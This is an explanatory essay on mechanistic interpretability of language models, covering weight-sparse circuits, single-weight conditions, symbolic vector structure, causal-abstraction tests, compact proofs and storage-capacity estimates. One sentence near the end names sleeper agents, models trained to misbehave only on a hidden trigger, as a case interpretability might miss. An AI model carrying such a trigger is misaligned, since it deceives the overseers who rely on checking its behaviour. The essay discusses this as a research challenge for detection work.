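When one or two features are present, an MLP can suppress the negative values and still identify the right features, but when all three are present, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics in a large body of text.

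Superposition makes the weights hard to read. Neither of the two numbers stands for anything by itself, and any weight that multiplies one of them acts on a mixture of hunger, dogs and onions. Much of a weight's effect may be interference that other weights have to cancel.

It is unclear how badly this affects real models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, so the neurons may be less tangled than many researchers assumed.

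### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage superposition during training. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step. They gradually lowered the number kept, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model connects to only a few places in the residual stream, so training can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

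They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. A circuit's nodes are neurons, single entries in a head's query, key or value vectors, and points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero weights between two nodes.

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with a cross-entropy of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They fixed the output of every other node at its average over the training text. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

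### Closing a string

Python programmers can put a piece of text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. A detector neuron is positive for either kind of mark. A type neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
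2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
3. A positive result makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative result makes a single one more likely.

In the style of RASP, this amounts to four lines. The model's tokens for the opening marks include the bracket before them:

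```
detector = (tokens == '("') + (tokens == "('")
type     = (tokens == '("') - (tokens == "('")
s        = select(detector, 1, ==)
closing  = aggregate(s, type)
```

This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to reading a program directly from a language model's weights, but the program is for only one task. The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

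### Counting brackets, and a predicted mistake

A Python list starts with "[" and ends with "]". If one list is inside another, the model may have to close both with "]]". In the circuit that chooses between "]" and "]]", a head in an early layer attends almost evenly to all the tokens so far and computes what share of them are opening brackets. A later head makes "]]" more likely if that share is above a threshold.

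This description implies that the method should fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give a share of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. That is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10 tokens, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. When Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists on the full model, it closed them with a single bracket, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, which the circuit also implied.

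The bracket-matching network that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids this weakness by using the start marker to turn shares back into counts. The circuit in the Python model does not make this correction.

A readable program should let people predict behaviour on new input, and few results on trained language models meet that standard as clearly as this one. However, Gao and colleagues merged some redundant parts by hand, and their description leaves out 11 attention entries and 48 neurons. They interpreted circuits for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In the third, two attention heads work in succession to retrieve whether a variable holds a set or a string.

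Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third. Drori also found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that works differently from the full model, so the successful predictions about long lists are more convincing evidence than the small size of the circuits.

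### The price of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, about the size of the largest TinyStories models, without losing interpretability. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so the method cannot directly produce a readable frontier model. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists unstable training and scalability as the method's main limitations.

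A sparse model might instead help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention layer and MLP. Each bridge translates the dense model's internal vectors into the sparse model's and back. During training, they ran hybrids that switched from one model to the other partway through, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

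In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They found the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value to the one for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability for a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar test, which changed the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The models had four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that a concept in the sparse model can correspond to something usable in the dense one, but not that the two models have matching circuits.

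Methods that need less compute restrict only part of the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), for example, trains an existing model further to make its attention patterns sparse while preserving its original loss. Such patterns should be easier to imitate with code, but the MLPs remain as they were.

### When a single weight matters

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles. They set the weight to zero and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate conditions in Python. For one weight in Gao and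 colleagues' model, the best was:

```
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

According to this condition, the weight matters only at the words "import" and "from", which Python programs use to load other code.

Two scores test a condition. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight is restored only where the condition holds. Inverse measures the same thing for the places where it does not hold:

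recovery = 1 − (L_condition − L_original) / (L_removed − L_original)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L_original) / (L_removed − L_original)

Each L is a cross-entropy. L_removed is measured without the weight, L_condition with the weight active only where the condition holds, and L_elsewhere with the weight active only elsewhere.

Suppose removing the weight raises cross-entropy by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the condition holds reduces the rise to 0.0001, so recovery is 90 percent. Restoring it only where the condition fails reduces the rise to 0.0009, so inverse is 10 percent. A good condition has high recovery and low inverse, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required at least 75 percent recovery and at most 25 percent inverse. A condition that is always true would meet both thresholds, so they also required the condition to hold at no more than half of all positions.

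The recovery formula has the same form as the "loss recovered" score for sparse autoencoders, but it is harder to inflate because the baseline model lacks only one weight.

A condition might still fit only the passages the language model used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each condition on ten new samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high enough. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

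| Model | On the original text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and were trained on the same stories. The dense models also show how easily a language model can find a plausible but wrong explanation. About one weight in eight seemed to have a clear condition at first, but almost none of these conditions held up.

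Weights with large effects were easier to explain. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of these weights passed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that the great majority of parameters have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 percent of the total and do nothing.

The true share of explainable weights could be higher than 15 percent, because most of the conditions only check the current token or its neighbours. None keeps track of a state such as being inside an open string, which the string-closing circuit has to do. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions.

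Even a perfect condition does not describe what the weight does. The example above, for instance, does not show which words become more likely after "import". One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems at first just to detect numbers, but the conditions for its nine input weights are more specific, and several pick out numbers with one, two or three digits. To explain the neuron, a reader would have to know how the nine combine.

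### Symbols inside the vectors

Code for a component is easier to write if the vectors it reads have a known structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' vectors follow a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. The formula represents a sentence as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role.

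A model could not represent this sentence just by adding up word vectors. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (0, 3), the sum is (2, 4) whichever animal does the chasing. Smolensky's method gives each role a vector too and multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, an operation known as the tensor product. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences then become different tables:

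```
cats chase dogs        dogs chase cats
     2  0                   0  2
     1  3                   3  1
```

The left column of each table holds the subject and the right column holds the object. With less convenient role vectors, the columns would be mixed together, but a simple calculation could still separate them. The full formula is

v = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b convert the table into a vector of the model's own size.

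McCoy and colleagues tried this most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They used six tasks: arithmetic, logical deduction, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence, such as turning it into the passive. For each task, they wrote a procedure that gives every token a role, such as "adjective describing the object". They trained the vectors in the formula to match the model's own. Then they replaced the model's vectors with the formula's for the whole problem, at every layer, and had the model write the answer.

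The 20-billion-weight model did almost as well when the formula's vectors replaced much of its internal state. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The model did worse with simpler sets of roles.

The formula also allows precise edits. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then answered as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time on average. On five of the six tasks, the formula also worked fairly well for pairings of words and roles that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

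This comes closer to a symbolic description of a large model than the work on single heads and weights does, but it describes only the vectors, not the process that produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to studying the structure of a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. A hand-written procedure assigns the roles, so how the network itself parses the sentence remains unexplained. The model's ordinary weights still turn the vectors into an answer. All the problems follow a few templates, and nobody has a list of roles for everything a story might contain.

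The formula may also be more regular than the model. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its final full stop. The network got 71 percent of the more complex sentences exactly right using vectors from GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96 percent using the formula's approximations of those vectors. The researchers conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately. Roles based on word order also fitted these vectors better than roles based on syntax.

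### Do the explained parts add up?

Nobody appears to have combined these methods in one model, and there is good reason to doubt that they would combine easily, partly because small errors accumulate. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight matrices in trained models with products of two sparse matrices. Replacing a single matrix in GPT-2 small raised cross-entropy only slightly, but replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices raised it to 3.90, a perplexity of about 49.

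Yan and colleagues then trained the remaining nonzero weights further, which lowered the perplexity to about 31. This matched a sparse model they had trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. Retraining is an effective repair, but it changes the parts. If those parts had been pieces of readable code, someone would have had to check that the descriptions were still true.

The published successes also cover the easiest cases. Replacing the first quarter of a model's attention patterns raised perplexity by 16 percent. If each further quarter raised it by the same proportion, replacing all of them would raise it by about 80 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because Hayes and colleagues started with the heads that matched best, and a substantial fraction of heads have an overlap below 60 percent.

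Explaining each part separately can also miss how the parts interact. An MLP suppresses negative values, so two inputs that each have no effect alone may together push a neuron above zero. Yan and colleagues measured many such interactions among the units that feed GPT-2's neurons. A list of conditions for single weights would not include these interactions, even if every condition were accurate.

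The string-closing circuit avoids this problem because Gao and colleagues traced the connections as well as the parts, which was feasible with only 9 edges. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and they accept that some complex behaviour may have no simple description. In their tasks, the model chooses between two tokens, and there is usually an exact rule for the right one. To explain why a model continues "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for" with "food", someone would have to trace everything that makes "food" more likely than thousands of other words.

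## Whether a matching program is the network's own algorithm

A program can match a network in three ways. It can give the same outputs on the tested inputs, give the same outputs on every possible input, or reach those outputs by the same internal steps. For most of the programs recovered so far, there is evidence only that they match on tested inputs. Huang and colleagues' 90 percent threshold, for instance, applies to sampled strings.

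A small task shows how far apart these claims are. Given four words, a network must say whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two, so that either both pairs match or both pairs differ. Here are two programs for it:

```
def pairs(a, b, c, d):
    left, right = (a == b), (c == d)
    return left == right

def crossed(a, b, c, d):
    odd, even = (a == c), (b == d)
    return odd == even
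```

If the only words are "dog" and "cat", there are 16 possible inputs, and both programs answer all 16 correctly. With a third word, they can give different answers. For "dog bird cat cat", `pairs` compares "dog" with "bird" and "cat" with "cat", finds one difference and returns False. `crossed` compares "dog" with "cat" and "bird" with "cat", finds two differences and returns True. Even when the only words are "dog" and "cat", the two programs work differently because they compare different positions.

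### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify part of a network before they interpret it, and the simplified version can go wrong just as `crossed` does. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The attention head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open, so the model can close it with the right type. To simplify this head, Friedman and colleagues kept only the few directions in which its 32-dimensional query and key vectors varied most across 1,000 training texts.

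With four directions, the simplified model nearly always predicted the same thing as the original on new texts whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The main directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed the finer differences between depths.

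Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues sent all of the head's attention to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original well until brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs it was slightly more accurate than the original, so anyone who studied it would have underestimated how often the original fails.

The team also trained four-layer models to predict Java code one character at a time, then simplified one attention head at a time by reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16. The largest gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar code came from simplifying a head that looks like an induction head, on words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, agreement with it fell to 75 percent on Java and to as low as 61 percent on programming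 languages that the model had never seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and there was no clear gap for Java with deeper nesting, so testing on unfamiliar input doesn't always reveal a poor substitute.

### Swapping values inside the network

Researchers test whether a network uses a program's steps by changing something inside the network and checking whether the program predicts the result. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if every change to the program's variables has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that "a network implements a program" means that the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

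The usual test is an interchange intervention. For `pairs`, it works like this:

1. Pick a variable, such as `left`, and some of the network's activations (its internal numbers) that might store it.
2. Pick a base input, "dog dog cat cat", and a source input, "dog cat dog dog".
3. Run the program on the base input, but give `left` the value it has for the source input. "Dog" and "cat" differ, so `left` becomes False. `right` is still True, and the answer changes from True to False.
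4. Run the network on the source input and record the chosen activations. Then run it on the base input and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
5. Check whether the network's answer also changes to False.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the program and the network produce the same output.

A single swap can support the wrong program. Suppose the network runs `crossed`, and the chosen activations store `odd`. The swap above still changes its answer to False, as `pairs` predicts. With "dog dog dog cat" as the source instead, `left` is True for both inputs, so `pairs` predicts no change. But `odd` changes, so the network's answer flips. This second swap distinguishes the programs using only "dog" and "cat", which comparing ordinary outputs could not do.

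Trained networks seldom store each variable in a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the same-or-different task, in which no group of neurons matched the variables of `pairs`. The researchers found a match after rotating the space of activations so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. This kind of translation is called an alignment map, and an optimiser can search for the one that gives the highest accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model built on LLaMA.

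### Many explanations for one network

Interchange interventions would show whether a program is the network's own algorithm if only one program could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every sub-network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways.

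They then started instead from two different programs for XOR and looked for activations that passed every interchange test. They found such activations for both programs, with 159 successful alignments in total.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This may be because XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, so the tests rule out few alternatives, while training on more gates leaves fewer that fit. A language model performs far more tasks than these networks but also has vastly more parts, so the two effects may work against each other.

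Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a different weakness, in the alignment map. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every program for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. One assumption is that each layer's activations contain all the information about the input. A flexible map can then compute any of the program's variables from those activations, and the test counts that computation as the network's.

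This also happened in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, including untrained versions with random weights. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With a flexible map, the untrained models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, although they cannot do the task.

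Two other results from Sutter and colleagues make this less alarming. For the largest model, the accuracy of rotation-like maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. The flexible maps did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit the maps. A score on new names is therefore much better evidence than a score on familiar ones.

Restricting the map to simple linear functions helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can still link unrelated features into a false variable. In one example, a subject's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar problem with rotations in 2023, warning that a swap can work through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*,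 Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that defining illusions this way would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their alignments.

For larger models, it is still unclear how much the alternatives differ in substance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text for a fixed task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, and found that circuits with different components were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a researcher makes in the analysis, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high.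 So the number of explanations depends on the method and the input as well as the network.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single one out. For example, `pairs` and `crossed` are equally long, and swapping the second and third words turns one into the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case where a symmetry of the model itself swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

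Méloux and colleagues consider the more relaxed view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Geiger and colleagues also think the choice of alignment maps should depend on what the explanation is for, and they stress generalisation and prediction. This seems the most promising reply, because it leads to a test that a bad alignment can fail. Researchers fit the map on some inputs, then use it to predict the effect of swaps on quite different ones. *Position* (2026) would go further and require every paper with a causal claim to list the assumptions behind it and stress-test at least one.

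### Proofs as a test of understanding

A mathematical proof about a network is valid only if the network behaves as stated, so a flexible map can't make a false claim provable. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use such proofs to grade explanations. They prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, a figure that the true accuracy cannot fall below. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should shorten the proof by showing which cases need no separate check.

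Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy, and the researchers found that they all work in much the same way. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Calculations | Accuracy proved |
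|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | attention also depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) inputs. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues showed that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. The sub-cubic proofs avoid this cubic growth by splitting the calculation into parts and assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

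Shorter proofs therefore gave looser bounds, but the loss was smaller when the explanation was more faithful. The explanation implies that one pattern, based on size, accounts for the head's attention scores. For proofs of the same kind and length, the bound tended to be tighter in models where this pattern was more dominant.

A weak bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is bad, because the bound also depends on the proof writer's skill. A sub-cubic proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9 percent accuracy without one algebraic trick for adding up error terms. The same caution applies to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which used compact proofs to compare two explanations of the same network. In one example, the proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100 percent accuracy, while the proof based on the other guaranteed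 nothing.

The main obstacle is noise, the many small numbers in a trained network that follow no known pattern. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was useless. In the real network the errors mostly don't build up, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why.

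The same difficulty appears in a small language model. A compact proof can bound a model's loss on a fixed body of text without requiring anyone to know the correct probability of "food". *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, without writing a new proof by hand for every model. On a TinyStories model with 33 million weights, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features feeding the same neuron. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy, which should make future bounds tighter.

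Another option is to give up the guarantee and estimate what typically happens. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it, by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks had random weights and no attention. The method would have to handle the structure that training creates before we could use it to learn much about a language model.

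### Which uses need the network's own steps

Someone who wants to run a readable program instead of the network doesn't need the network's own algorithm. The program only has to perform well on the inputs it will receive, so `crossed` is good enough if nobody types "bird". A readable program can also perform better than the network, as Friedman and colleagues' simplified model did on deeply nested brackets.

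That improvement would be a defect in a program meant to predict the network's failures, because such a program has to be wrong wherever the network is wrong. Gao and colleagues could predict their Python model's mistake on long nested lists because they knew its method. A program that counted brackets correctly would have matched the model on short lists but failed to predict its mistake on long ones. The hardest case is a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. A program fitted to ordinary text could match such a model perfectly on that text and contain no sign of the trigger.

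Even then, the explanation doesn't have to be complete or unique. Gao and colleagues' incomplete description was still enough to predict the mistake, because it included the step that caused it. If two explanations fit, a researcher can look for an input for which they imply different outputs, such as "dog bird cat cat", and run the network on it.

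## How long a program for language must be

A program that only has to replace a language model can use any steps that work, but it still needs the information the task requires. Researchers have estimated how much information an English speaker knows about the language and measured how much a network can store. A language model of modest size can store more than a thousand times the estimate for a speaker.

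### What an English speaker knows

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, counted the bits a learner needs to pick the right possibility from all the plausible ones. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. Their best guess is that an adult has learned about 12.5 million bits, 96 percent of them about word meaning.

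| Kind of knowledge | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 553,809–40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134–1,394 |

The syntax figure comes from the ways the words of a sentence can group together. "Jack was hungry" has two possible groupings, (Jack was) hungry and Jack (was hungry), so a speaker needs one bit to know the right one. If every group has two parts, a sentence of n + 1 words has

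(2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

groupings. For 11 words that is 16,796, or about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English. They assumed that these sentences share almost no structure, since otherwise the sum would count some knowledge twice. For the upper estimate, they supposed that linguists could find twice as many such sentences.

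The total of 697 bits is too small to be the length of a grammar. The two-line Python function that chooses between "a" and "an" has 75 characters, which take 600 bits in ordinary text encoding. Divided among the English Resource Grammar's 298 types of syntactic rule, 697 bits would be just over two bits per type. The correct groupings of 111 sentences also don't include the rules a program would need to group a new sentence or reject "the dogs barks". The figure is better evidence that syntax is a small part of what people learn than it is of how short a program for syntax could be.

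For meaning, Mollica and Piantadosi treated each word as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning the word narrows its meaning from the whole space to that region. They took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and compared each noun's distance to far-away words, R, with its distance to near ones, r. They calculated the information per dimension as ½ log₂(R/r), which was usually between 0.5 and 2 bits, and settled on 1. Multiplying 40,000 words and idioms by 300 dimensions gives 12 million bits. (If R and r are standard deviations, as the paper states, the ½ should not be there. Removing it would double the result, which would still be within their range.)

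The lower estimate assumes that children are born with all 40,000 meanings and only have to match them to words. Three words can be matched to three meanings in six ways. With 40,000 of each, specifying the right match takes 553,809 bits.

The blog post *How much information is in a language?* objects to both methods. Many meanings don't exist until people have language to construct them, so a child cannot simply attach words to them. The 12 million bits also leave out the information needed to specify what the 300 dimensions stand for, and it is doubtful that every meaning fits into such a simple space.

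The missing dimensions matter most for a program, because a list of 300 ones and zeros for "hungry" is useless without code that uses it to raise the probability of "food". Mollica and Piantadosi also left out people's knowledge of which words are likely to follow which, because they had no good way to count it without counting the same facts twice. A language model needs that knowledge, so their estimate of 12.5 million bits is probably too low for a program that predicts text.

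### What a language model can store

Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on random facts, which it can learn only by memorising them. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies. They found about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit with 100 presentations, as reported in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of test and puts the content of one biography, without the name, at about 47.6 bits. That is enough to pick out one of 200 trillion possible combinations of details, and it would take up about 24 weights at 2 bits per weight.

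Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives one of these sequences a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, anyone with the model could encode it in 100 bits, so the model must hold the other 604. The researchers added up the bits held over whole datasets, and as the datasets grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused.

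The newest measurement is closer to the lower figure. Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest transformer that could perfectly memorise each of several sets of random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. They emphasise the more striking result that the network's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also needs a vector for every entity, and these vectors made up 99 percent of the weights in the largest model. Across all weights, storage seems to level off at slightly more than 2 bits per weight.

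We convert these rates into printed pages by assuming 2,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character. The ranges below use 2 and 3.6 bits per weight.

| | Bits | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| English speaker, best guess | 12.5 million | 780 |
| TinyStories model with 2.5 million weights | 5–9 million | 310–560 |
| TinyStories model with 33 million weights | 66–119 million | 4,100–7,400 |
| Language model with 8 billion weights | 16–29 billion | 1.0–1.8 million |

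An 8-billion-weight model can therefore store roughly 1,300 to 2,300 times as much as the estimate for a speaker. The comparison is uneven because that estimate leaves out facts about the world, which the model must store in the same weights as its grammar. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion weights, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Basareh and colleagues suspect that longer training would have given a more favourable result.

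The page counts for models measure how much they can store, so a program with the same abilities could be shorter. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they are full, then begin to replace this memorisation with general patterns. A readable program could leave out any passages the model still has memorised. Regular facts also take less space than random ones. Basareh and colleagues' transformers could memorise most sets of facts with a smaller width when every fact in a relation also held in reverse, as with "is a sibling of".

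Readable text stores information inefficiently. The 47.6 bits of a biography fit into six characters of code, but a reader would want a few sentences. A readable version of everything an 8-billion-weight model can store could easily take more than a million pages. For the small TinyStories models, the same calculation gives a length closer to a long book or a shelf of books, which is at least a conceivable project.

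### A theorem about powerful predictors

These estimates describe particular speakers and networks. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a lower limit on the length of any predictor with sufficiently general abilities.

The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so 010101... has very low complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n minus a fixed constant.

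The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor:

```
def contrary(predictor):
    sequence = []
    while True:
        sequence.append(1 - predictor(sequence))
```

At every step, this program runs the predictor and appends the opposite of the predicted bit to its output. Suppose the predictor first predicts 0 and after that always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The program then produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and every prediction is wrong.

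The contrary program consists of the predictor plus a few lines, so the complexity of its sequence is at most that of the predictor plus a constant c. The predictor never learns this sequence. If it can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the contrary sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity is greater than n − c. The same bound holds for a predictor that gives probabilities, since the program can always add the bit with the lower predicted probability.

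This theorem sets no minimum length for a program for English. It applies only to a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including the one designed to defeat it. A program for English can fail on all sequences designed to defeat it and still write good English. The theorem also doesn't show that a predictor must be as complex as whatever it predicts, although people sometimes cite it as proof of this in arguments about AI. Legg's paper gives a simple counterexample, a predictor that always guesses 0. It learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complex the beginning is.

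Legg also allows the predictor unlimited data and time, so a short program that has to read a whole library before it predicts well would still count as simple.

### Code and data

The length of a program for language depends on whether you count its data. The n-gram predictor has four lines of code, but its index takes up terabytes. Karpathy's short Python file can run a GPT, but only with the weights that training produces.

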